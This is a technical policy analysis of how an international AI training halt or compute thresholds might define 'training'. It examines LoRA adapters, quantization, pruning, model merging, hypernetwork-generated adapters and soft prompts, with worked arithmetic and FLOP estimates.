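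### What the texts turn on

Lawmakers have used five different criteria, sometimes in combination:

| Text | Status | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposals, 2024 | Not final when the underlying order was revoked | Learning from data |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force | Computation spent |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Computation spent |
| Model-weight export rule | Rescission announced May 2025 | Computation spent, then export |
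| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Computation and cost |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Signed, with amendments agreed | Computation and cost, or distillation |
| AI Act, Recital 111 | Interpretive | Purpose of enhancing capability |
| EU one-third rule | Non-binding guidance | Significant modification, estimated from computation |
| SB 53 | In force | Computation, including material modifications |
| S. 2938, definition of a developer | Bill | Substantial modification |
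| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Capability |

None of these texts relies on weight change alone. Besides the Commission's phrase about parameter updates, the closest wording is in Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". This describes training as something that happens to weights, but "fitting" implies adjusting them to match data, so it is narrower than "updates", much as "optimizes" is in the MIRI draft. The definition also serves a different purpose, which is to identify the data that the Act's quality rules cover.

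Legislators have had little need to define exactly what counts as training, because their compute thresholds are so high. A law that applies only from 10^26 operations gives the same result whether or not a fine-tuning job of 10^19 operations counts as training. A complete halt to training has no such threshold, so its drafters could not simply borrow one of these definitions.

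## Adapters and low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers who fine-tune a large language model leave its original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs together with the frozen model. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call the de facto standard for efficient fine-tuning. If an agreement identified a model by its original weights alone, a developer could fine-tune it with LoRA for months, and none of that work would count as training under the weight-update test.

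### How LoRA works

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix W, and full fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and adding a correction built from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + (α/r) × B(Ax)

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Training then has four steps, and the developer repeats the last three many times:

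1. The developer fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. The correction is therefore zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly like the original.
2. The forward pass computes Wx and the correction and adds them together.
3. The backward pass carries the error signal back through the model but calculates gradients only for B and A.
4. The optimizer changes B and A and leaves W alone.

The toy model can show this, although an adapter saves nothing at that size. If we freeze w at 2.18 and add two numbers, b = 0 and a = 0.5, the output becomes (w + b × a) × x. For an input of 3, the model still returns 6.54, while the correct answer is 9. The gradient for b is −14.76 × 0.5 = −7.38, so with a learning rate of 0.01, b rises to about 0.074. The gradient for a is zero in this round because b was zero. The model now returns about 6.65, as if its weight were 2.217, but w is still 2.18.

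The reduction in trained numbers is large when the matrix is large. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B contains 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A contains the same, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many. Multiplying B by A still produces a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but one that is the sum of only 16 simple patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the changes needed in fine-tuning are simple enough to fit this form.

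### Merged and unmerged adapters

In the formula above, the adapter is unmerged, meaning the computer keeps W, B and A separate and adds the adapter's output to W's for each input. A developer can also merge the adapter by calculating W′ = W + (α/r) × BA once and then running W′ alone. Both forms give the same outputs apart from rounding. Merging makes the model slightly faster to run, and subtracting (α/r) × BA from W′ recovers W.

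Unmerged adapters let many customized versions share one frozen model. Hu and colleagues made adapters of about 35 megabytes for GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes. A hundred customized versions would take about 354 gigabytes with adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. Current software can apply different adapters to different users' requests in the same batch.

Developers use unmerged adapters for very large models too. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. The servers that generate the model's answers load the original weights, "never rewrite" them, and receive only a new adapter after each training step. In a 12-hour run on 64 NVIDIA GB300 chips, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent while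 the original weights stayed the same.

### Three readings of "the model"

Whether the 12-hour run on Kimi K3 was training depends on what an agreement means by "the model." The term could mean only the base file, which fits the proposal to define W as the contents of a registered file. The run would then not count as training, because nobody changed the file's contents or the copy on the servers.

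The same reading gives the opposite answer for a very similar run. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) also trained adapters by reinforcement learning, but their inference software could not run adapters that small, so they merged the adapter into the base weights at every training step and generated answers with the merged weights. Those weights no longer matched the base file, so this run would count as training. An agreement should not treat two such similar runs differently because of the limits of their inference software.

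Merging a finished adapter exposes the same problem. At rank 16, the merge takes about 32 FLOP per weight, as much arithmetic as training the adapter on eight tokens. Under the base-file reading, the merge would count as training, but the weeks of work that produced the adapter would not.

A second reading covers the base file plus any adapter the system loads at run time. Under this reading, training B and A counts as training whether or not the developer merges them into the base file. The original model is a natural starting point for the comparison, because an adapter whose B is all zeros leaves it unchanged.

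This reading needs a rule for servers with many adapters. A server that applies one adapter to Alice's request and another to Bob's changes which weights are in use, but it is only switching between finished models. The agreement could treat each pairing of a base model with an adapter as a separate model. Sun and colleagues' criterion doesn't quite settle the matter, because it groups together trained parts that are useless separately. An adapter is useless without its base model, but the base model works alone.

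How an agreement counts models also affects its FLOP totals. Suppose a company trains 100 adapters for one base model, each with 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Each run is below the MIRI draft's 10^22 threshold for monitoring, but together they total 2 × 10^23, twice the draft's limit on post-training. Counting the adapters separately is reasonable if they never run together, since none benefits from the others' training. If the company merges each adapter into the model before training the next, the changes accumulate in one model, and the agreement should add up their FLOP.

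The third reading identifies a model with the function it computes, meaning the outputs it gives for every possible input. This best explains why merging seems harmless, since merging changes the numbers without changing the behavior. If an engineer doubles every number in an adapter's B matrix and halves every number in its A matrix, their product stays the same, so the model behaves as before. Unlike the run-time reading, the third reading would not count this edit as a weight change.

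| Workload | Base file only | All weights loaded at run time | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an adapter, unmerged throughout | Not training | Training | Training |
| Training an adapter, merging at each step | Training | Training | Training |
| Merging a finished adapter | Training | Training | Not training, if rounding is ignored |
| Doubling B and halving A | Not training | Training | Not training |
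| Answering requests with a finished adapter | Not training | Not training | Not training |

The third reading is hard to check. Inspectors cannot fingerprint a function the way they can a file, and they cannot try every possible input. They would also have to decide how large a rounding difference to ignore. In Morris and colleagues' runs, the merged and unmerged forms gave slightly different results, and the researchers had to add a statistical correction to keep the mismatch from disturbing training.

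The run-time reading therefore seems the best of the three, with an exception for merging. Inspectors could check a merge by having trusted hardware repeat it from the registered weights W, B and A and compare the fingerprints of the two results. Both merges would have to use the same number format and rounding rules.

### Few trained weights, but most of the computation

LoRA takes roughly 4 FLOP per weight per token, compared with 6 in ordinary training, even when it trains only 0.8 percent as many numbers. Freezing a weight saves only the 2 FLOP used to calculate how that weight should change. The error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones.

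*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, derives the exact number of multiplications per token for one N-by-N matrix. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications, each paired with an addition, while LoRA at rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. For N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications, or 67 percent of the 50.3 million that full fine-tuning takes.

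*LoRA* reported that its method cut GPT-3's training time by only about a quarter, although it cut the number of trained weights about 10,000-fold. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a much smaller model, with 675,609 weights, and found that LoRA cut the compute for the backward pass by 43 to 50 percent but barely affected the forward pass.

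A FLOP limit restricts adapter training nearly as much as full fine-tuning. For a model with 70 billion weights, 10^22 FLOP is enough to fine-tune every weight on 10^22 / (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 24 billion tokens, or to train a LoRA adapter on about 36 billion. The memory savings are much larger, because the developer needs no gradients or optimizer state for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

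Some adapters can be trained without a backward pass. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of only a few numbers by trial and error. Their program loads a candidate adapter, has the model attempt a batch of mathematics problems, and records how many it solves. A statistical model of the scores so far then proposes the next candidate. The language model only runs inference, and the search uses about 30 percent of the training FLOP of the standard reinforcement learning method they compared it with. The search still counts as training under the run-time reading, because it changes the numbers in the adapter. The MIRI clause also covers it, because the clause does not require gradients.

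### How much an adapter can change a model

Drafters might reasonably leave adapters out if they could make only superficial changes. The early evidence on this was mixed. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better, but Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found clear limits in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They used both methods to train Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on code and mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 percent of a set of programming problems, while the best model trained with an adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4 percent. Full fine-tuning had almost reached 22.4 percent after only 4 billion tokens.

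The gap nearly vanished when models were trained on smaller sets of questions and answers. A model with a rank-256 adapter solved 49.8 percent of the programming problems, and a fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7 percent, although adapters at lower ranks did worse. Adapters also generally preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, which is often an advantage for a developer.

*LoRA Without Regret* proposes that an adapter works as well as full fine-tuning until the data contain more information than the adapter can hold. Its experiments compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying a range of learning rates for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters with enough capacity learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss when attached to all layers. Adapters fell behind on larger datasets, and sometimes when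 each update averaged over many examples.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this because each attempt at a problem gives only about one bit of information, right or wrong. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, a run supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model they used has about 3 million numbers, far more than it needs. By the same reasoning, they predict, but did not test, that an adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that made 5.3 million attempts.

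Morris and colleagues went much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest patterns already present in each weight matrix and freezes them. Fixed random matrices determine how these patterns can combine, and the developer trains only a few multipliers, which all layers can share. With 13 multipliers, occupying 26 bytes, a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights improved from 76 to 91 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In a second experiment, they trained the same model on harder problems and averaged its scores on six benchmarks:

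| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers thus brought about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 brought 87 percent. (The top and bottom rows come from an earlier study, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.)

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by encouraging longer answers, so their result does not show that 26 bytes can teach a model mathematics. In the second experiment, the untrained model scored 88.2 percent on the grade-school problems, so much of the jump from 76 to 91 may be due to how the researchers posed the questions. The method also worked much worse when the model learned from worked solutions instead of reinforcement learning, and nobody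 has shown that it works outside mathematics.

How much a model improves when only a few numbers are trained also depends on the model. Kulkarni and colleagues ran 2,098 training runs on ten models. Their trial-and-error search raised a Qwen model's score on a harder mathematics benchmark by 10.3 points with four trained numbers. But under standard reinforcement learning, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained at most 1.9 points with four numbers or fewer. Even Qwen gained more when more numbers were trained, with 16.9 points from 256 numbers and 28.5 from an ordinary LoRA adapter with 81 million.

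Other recent comparisons mostly show small differences between ordinary adapters and full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored 84.45 percent on a test of recognizing unsafe prompts and full fine-tuning scored 84.07, once both had suitable learning rates. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME. An exception is *Judging the Judges* (2026), where full fine-tuning scored 0.330 with the best of three methods of scoring answers. A rank-32 adapter scored 0.295 with all three, which suggests that it had run out of capacity.

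Adapters are a poor substitute for training on tens of billions of new tokens, but they can do most of what developers want from post-training. An agreement that limits post-training therefore has to cover them.

### Naming adapters in the rule

The MIRI clause probably covers adapters already, because it lists fine-tuning as an example of training and the numbers in B and A help specify how information moves through the network. An agreement that defines W by a registered file would need to mention adapters expressly to cover them. Mentioning them in the MIRI clause too would add only a few words and prevent a dispute.

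The legal test could treat the weights of any adapter the system applies, whether separate or merged, as part of the model's weights. It could also specify that merging a registered adapter into a registered model is not training. A developer who trained an adapter would then be training the model, but a company that only used the finished adapter would not. The test should not name LoRA, since TinyLoRA and dozens of other variants already exist.

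Adapters make it unworkable to exempt small changes by setting a minimum share of weights that a workload must change, because the share depends on how one counts. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an unmerged adapter changes none of the original weights and adds new ones equal to 0.8 percent of their number. Merging the adapter may change nearly all 16.8 million original weights. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers amount to less than a hundred-millionth of the model, but merging them can alter billions of weights.

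Requiring a minimum size for each change would not fix the floor. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) compared a model's weights before and after reinforcement learning. It counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the original weights, a measure of how widely they vary. No weight moved that much, with LoRA or with full fine-tuning. A floor using that cutoff would exempt even a run that updated the entire model.

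A floor based on computation, such as the EU's one-third rule, is easier to apply but would still exempt some effective adapters. Morris and colleagues' run on grade-school problems generated 90,000 answers of at most 4,096 tokens each. At 2 FLOP per weight per token for generation and 4 for training, it took at most 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. The run would need no approval under that draft, however the drafters defined the model. Under a complete halt, its legality would depend entirely on whether the definition included the 13 new numbers.

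## Weight changes without training: quantization, pruning, merging and generated weights

Engineers can change billions of weights in a few moments by merging an adapter into its base model, rounding weights to make a model smaller, combining several models into one, or installing adapters generated by another network. These operations often use no loss function, backward pass or optimizer step, but they still count as training under the bare weight-update test. Some slightly damage a model, while others give it new abilities.

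### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly keep weights in 16 bits, which allow about 65,000 different values, while 4 bits allow only 16. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4 and can run on cheaper hardware.

The simplest method is plain rounding. Suppose a layer has the weights 0.31, −0.70, 0.12 and 0.04:

1. The program divides the largest absolute value, 0.70, by 7 to get a scale of 0.1.
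2. It divides each weight by the scale, which gives 3.1, −7, 1.2 and 0.4.
3. It rounds these to 3, −7, 1 and 0, which fit in 4 bits each, and stores them with the scale.
4. To run the model, the computer multiplies by the scale again and gets 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.

If all four inputs are 1, the layer's output moves from −0.23 to −0.3. Plain rounding uses no data and cannot teach the model anything. It takes about as much arithmetic as training on a single token.

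Other methods use calibration data, a small sample of text that shows which rounding errors matter. The best known is GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues published in 2022. It rounds the weights in a layer in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. Suppose two weights are both 0.34, the scale is 0.1, and their inputs are always equal in the sample text. With inputs of 1, the correct output is 0.68, but plain rounding gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the lost 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.4, which gives an output of 0.7. The second weight ends up farther from its original value than it would with plain rounding, but the layer behaves more like the original.

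Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. GPTQ used about 262,000 tokens of calibration data and took about four hours on one NVIDIA A100 chip. The chip's top speed is about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run used at most 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring.

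Quantization-aware training is different because it is training. The developer runs the usual cycle but rounds the weights in every forward pass, while the optimizer adjusts an unrounded copy. If an update moves a weight in the copy from 0.31 to 0.33, the rounded weight stays at 0.3, and it changes to 0.4 only once the copy passes 0.35. A round of training can therefore change none of the weights that people will eventually run, so W has to include the unrounded copy. Developers mostly use the method to recover accuracy, but the same run could also teach the model new skills.

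### Pruning

Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the ones closest to zero. If an engineer prunes half of the four weights above, 0.31 and −0.70 remain. Magnitude pruning needs no data, but it can remove weights that affect the output more than the ones it keeps. If the third input is typically 10 and the first is typically 1, the removed third weight would have contributed 1.2 to the output, while the first, which was kept, contributes only 0.31.

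SparseGPT, a pruning method that Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, also uses calibration text to choose which weights to remove, and adjusts the rest to compensate. It removed more than 100 billion of OPT-175B's weights in under 4.5 hours with little effect on perplexity.

Many developers retrain a model after pruning it. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, but they had to retrain the remaining weights. An agreement could easily treat pruning and retraining as separate workloads, and only the retraining needs to count as training.

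Some methods delete whole layers, which leaves W′ with fewer weights than W. Inspectors then cannot compare the two weight by weight, so the agreement has to specify that the smaller model is a version of the larger one.

Compression without retraining rarely improves a model's answers, but it lets the same chips run more copies of a model, or a larger model than would otherwise fit. Although this more efficient use of models could matter for safety, an agreement on training would not restrict it.

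### Merging fine-tuned models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. It normally works only if the models descend from the same base model, so that corresponding weights play similar roles. The simplest merge is an average:

new weights = λ × (weights of model 1) + (1 − λ) × (weights of model 2)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each model contributes. The calculation takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, half as much arithmetic as training on one token.

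*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a more flexible method. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, and an engineer can add it to a model or subtract it. Here is a base model with only two weights and two fine-tuned versions of it:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Math model | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Japanese model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
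| Math task vector | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese task vector | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 2.25 | 1.3 |
| Base model plus both task vectors | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Base model minus the math task vector | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Averaging two fine-tuned models halves each one's weight changes, while adding both task vectors to the base model keeps the changes in full. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reports that adding several vectors can produce one model that does well on all the tasks. Subtracting a vector can remove a behavior, such as writing toxic text, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

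In the example, the two vectors change weight 1 in opposite directions. Conflicts like this can ruin a merge. A method called TIES discards the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. Another, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both have settings that someone has to choose, and the choice greatly affects the result.

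### Letting test scores choose the recipe

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI automated that choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, each with about 7 billion weights and all descended from the same base. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, proposed a recipe of six numbers. The program merged the models accordingly and scored the result on 1,069 mathematics questions in Japanese. After 1,000 such trials, the researchers kept the best model and tested it on 250 other questions:

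| Model | Correct answers in Japanese |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| Merge with standard TIES settings | 4.4% |
| Merge with standard DARE and TIES settings | 35.2% |
| Best parent fine-tuned on the 1,069 questions | 43.2% |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% |

The search thus produced a bigger gain than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The comparison favors merging somewhat, because the merged model draws on the earlier training of three models and each fine-tuned model draws on one. The search also took roughly 170 times as much arithmetic, if the texts were equally long. It ran inference on every question 1,000 times, at 2 FLOP per weight per token, while fine-tuning an adapter passed over the questions three times, at about 4 FLOP per weight per token. The search's total was still small, at about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP if each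 question and answer took 500 tokens.

Akiba and colleagues also built models by stacking layers from different parents, leaving the weights inside each layer unchanged. The search chose the order of the layers and a set of numbers that scale what passes between them. The resulting model scored 36.4 percent, and a model combining both methods scored 55.2 percent. If W covers only the layers' original weights, an inspector would find no change in a model that can do something none of its parents could. The scaling numbers have to count as weights too, since performance fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers removed them.

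Later work improved the search but showed its limits. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, merged a mathematics model with one trained to carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. The merged model averaged 63.5 percent on the two skills, compared with 47.6 percent for the better parent. It kept nearly all of the shopping ability but scored only 40.2 percent in mathematics, down from the mathematics model's 74.2. Each search ran for about 24 hours on four H100s, which could perform at most about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP in that time.

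In another experiment, Abrantes and colleagues started with image classifiers that had only 19,210 weights each, all set at random. They merged the classifiers, mutated them at random and kept the best. The classifiers learned to recognize handwritten digits, so merging was part of a method for training a model from scratch. The researchers left out the mutations for language models because random changes do not work well in models that large.

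Research in 2026 has mostly looked for better or more efficient searches. *EvoGM* (2026) merged 20 specialized image models and reached an average score of 0.636, slightly above the older search algorithm's 0.627 with the same budget. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that Bayesian optimization, a statistical method, can find competitive recipes with far fewer evaluations. Merging is also easy to try because, as Sakana AI notes, widely used open-source tools now include its evolutionary method.

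### Networks that write weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another model. In current work on language models, those weights usually form a LoRA adapter. Developers train the hypernetwork once, which takes data and backward passes. After that, it can produce a new adapter in a single forward pass.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypernetwork, trained on 479 tasks, that generates an adapter from a description of a task. The Decoder puts the hypernetwork's size at 5 to 55 million weights, depending on the version. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights averaged 55.8 percent on ten benchmarks with a plain prompt, 60.6 percent with the task description in the prompt, and 67.7 percent with a generated adapter. On the eight benchmarks where the researchers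 also trained a separate adapter for each task, the trained adapters averaged 75.8 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for the generated ones.

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, by Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes a network that generates an adapter after seeing a batch of sample questions without answers. The paper's headline gain of up to 30 percent is over adapters trained on other datasets, which often do worse than the original model. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 66.3 percent on grade-school mathematics, though it rose from 38.3 to 51.6 percent on a set of science questions. The paper also reports a jump from 32.3 to 64.1 percent in programming, but the higher figure counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the score was 32.7 percent, and the paper does not specify how many attempts the original model had.

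Hypernetworks can also write facts into weights. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), a hypernetwork takes a document and produces an adapter that lets a model answer questions about the document without having the text in its prompt. On one set of long documents, a model with about 2 billion weights reached 86 percent of the score it got with the text in its prompt. Producing the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Ordinary training of an adapter on 25 generated questions took 465 seconds and reached 75 percent. The researchers expect that ordinary training would probably score higher with hundreds or thousands of questions, but it would take much longer.

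In 2026 the method spread to instructions and to larger models. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions for household tasks in a text-based simulation into adapters. The model completed 74.3 percent of the tasks with an adapter and 52.9 percent with the same instructions in its prompt. The hypernetwork had also learned from successful attempts by a stronger model, so the written instructions do not account for the whole gain. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. When reproducing an unseen document, the model predicted 84.9 percent of the tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4 percent without it. This measures how much of the text the adapter stored, and is only weak evidence that the model could use the text.

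In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork to update a model each time it fails a task. A supervisor model generates a written explanation of the mistake, the hypernetwork turns the explanation into a new adapter, and the model tries again. On a simulated shopping site, this beat a common reinforcement learning method by 4.8 percent. The weights change after every failure and the changes help, much as in reinforcement learning, but the loop has no backward pass.

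### What the two rules make of this

The bare rule has a problem before it reaches any of these cases. Quantizing or merging normally writes a new file and leaves the old ones as they were, so a lawyer could argue that nobody updated anything. The rule should therefore cover workloads that produce new weights from existing ones, as well as those that overwrite them. The table assumes this wording, and also that adapters belong to W:

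| Operation | Data used | Effect on capability | Bare rule | MIRI clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, magnitude pruning | None | Usually falls | Training | Not training |
| GPTQ, SparseGPT | Small text sample | Usually falls slightly | Training | Probably not training |
| Quantization-aware training | Training data | Can rise | Training | Training |
| Merging with a fixed recipe | None | Can rise or fall | Training | Disputed |
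| Evolutionary merging | Scored questions | Can rise | Training | Probably training |
| Installing a generated adapter | A description or document | Can rise | Training | Disputed |

Under a complete halt, a rule that counts every weight change as training would stop a company from rounding a model's weights to fit on cheaper chips. The MIRI clause uses the word "optimizes", which excludes plain rounding. GPTQ is harder to classify because it minimizes an error on sample data. But that error measures how far the model's behavior moves from the original's, so a perfect result would only reproduce the original model.

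An express exemption for compression would be safer than relying on one verb. It could cover operations meant to reproduce a registered model's outputs with fewer bits or fewer weights. It would also need a cap on data or computation, because distilling a large model into a small one has the same aim. GPTQ calibrates on 262,000 tokens, so a cap of a few million would probably allow calibration without allowing much training.

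Merging is harder to classify. Averaging two models with λ = 0.5 uses no data, score or search, so it hardly counts as optimizing by a search or learning method, as the clause requires. Yet the standard DARE and TIES merge beat all three of its parent models in Akiba and colleagues' test. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a family of methods as explicit optimization. One of them weights each parameter by its estimated importance to each model. If weight 1 in the example matters three times as much to the math model as to the Japanese one, the merged value is (3 × 2.6 + 1.9) / 4 = 2.425. This is the exact solution to an optimization problem, but a formula gives it without any search.

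Evolutionary merging fits the MIRI clause much better, because scores guide the search. The search adjusts six settings that determine billions of weights, so a developer would have only a weak argument that it doesn't adjust the model's parameters. But if the developer publishes the winning recipe, anyone can repeat the merge in seconds without searching, and the clause might not cover them even though they end up with the same model.

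The optimization behind a generated adapter happens earlier, when someone trains the hypernetwork. Installing the adapter is close to prompting, since the user supplies a document and the model answers questions about it. It would be strange to prohibit this during a halt while allowing the user to paste the same document into a chat. But Text-to-LoRA nearly matched adapters trained separately for each task, so a rule that ignored hypernetworks would leave a substitute for fine-tuning unregulated.

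A reasonable compromise is to treat the hypernetwork and the model it modifies as one system. Training the hypernetwork would then count as training the model, and running an approved hypernetwork would count as inference. Inspectors could not list every adapter in advance, but they could rerun the hypernetwork on the same document, under the same rounding rules, and compare the adapters' fingerprints.

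### Inherited computation

A merge takes almost no computation, so a FLOP limit has little effect on it unless the computation used to train the parent models counts toward the merged model's total. For example, the predecessor of the Japanese parent model in Akiba and colleagues' merge had trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. That training took about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 500 times the estimate for the merging search.

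Compressed models are the easy case. A quantized or pruned model should inherit the original's full training compute, because otherwise rounding the weights would reset the total to zero.

Adding the parents' totals for a merged model would count their shared training twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and fine-tunes two copies with 4 × 10^22 each. Each copy's total is 6.4 × 10^23, and the two add up to 1.28 × 10^24, above the MIRI draft's limit for any training. But the developer used only 6 × 10^23 + 2 × (4 × 10^22) = 6.8 × 10^23. The agreement should count each piece of earlier training once, however many parents share it. The same rule works when a developer averages several checkpoints from a single run.

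If a merged model's ancestors predate the agreement, it should inherit only the training they received after the agreement began. This would be consistent with the MIRI draft's treatment of fine-tuning, which classes new training on an old model as post-training and allows up to 10^23 FLOP of it. If merged models inherited all earlier computation, averaging two versions of DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal however trivial the change, because R1's original training already exceeds the draft's limit. Under the proposed rule, two versions of an old model, each fine-tuned with 6 × 10^22 FLOP since the agreement began, would be legal separately, but their merger would have 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the post-training limit.

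This leaves out merges of models that all existed beforehand. Their inherited total would be zero, and the search for a good recipe could use less than a thousandth of the compute set as the monitoring threshold, but the merged model might still have a combination of skills that no earlier model had. Most of the evidence comes from models with around 7 billion weights, so it is unclear how much merging would add to the strongest models. If drafters are worried about such merges, they would do better to require approval for the merged weights than to lower the FLOP limit, which would not help much.

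Inherited computation is also an imperfect guide to capability. Abrantes and colleagues' merged model would inherit all of the computation used to train its mathematics parent, even though it lost almost half of that parent's score. Subtracting a task vector to remove toxic behavior would add the computation that produced the vector to the inherited total. That total is best understood as a rough upper limit on what training could have contributed.

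Often nobody can calculate the total. Akiba and colleagues note that publishers commonly release a model's weights without its training data or detailed methods, as was the case for all three parent models they used. An agreement could require developers to record the total for new models. It would also need a default, like the one in the European Commission's one-third rule, for older models with unknown histories, and that default would decide many cases.

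## Trained numbers outside the weights: soft prompts, caches and steering vectors

Merging changes a model's weights without a backward pass. Some other methods run a training cycle, with a loss, a backward pass and an optimizer, but keep the model's weights frozen and store the trained numbers elsewhere. Under the bare weight-update test, these methods count as training only if the agreement includes those numbers in W.

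### Soft prompts and prefixes

A language model starts by looking up each token in its embedding table, a matrix of weights with one row per token. An ordinary prompt can only select rows that already exist. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction. Their method, prompt tuning, puts new rows in front of the user's text and trains only those rows:

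1. The developer fills the new rows with starting values, such as the embeddings of common words.
2. The forward pass runs on the new rows followed by the text.
3. The backward pass carries the error signal through the frozen layers to the new rows.
4. The optimizer changes the new rows and nothing else.

A soft prompt is a string of trained tokens that correspond to no words. A soft prompt of 100 tokens, each 4,096 numbers wide, contains 409,600 trained numbers. Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts with Google's T5 models on a set of eight language tasks. They did worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller models but matched it on the model with 11 billion weights, where even a single trained token gave strong results.

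Prefix tuning, also from 2021, trains numbers at every layer. In a chatbot's model these are keys and values, which the model uses as if they belonged to earlier tokens. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the usual kind of language model, a soft prompt has exactly the same effect as a prefix made of the keys and values the soft prompt produces. An engineer could therefore run a soft prompt once, keep the resulting KV cache and delete the soft prompt.

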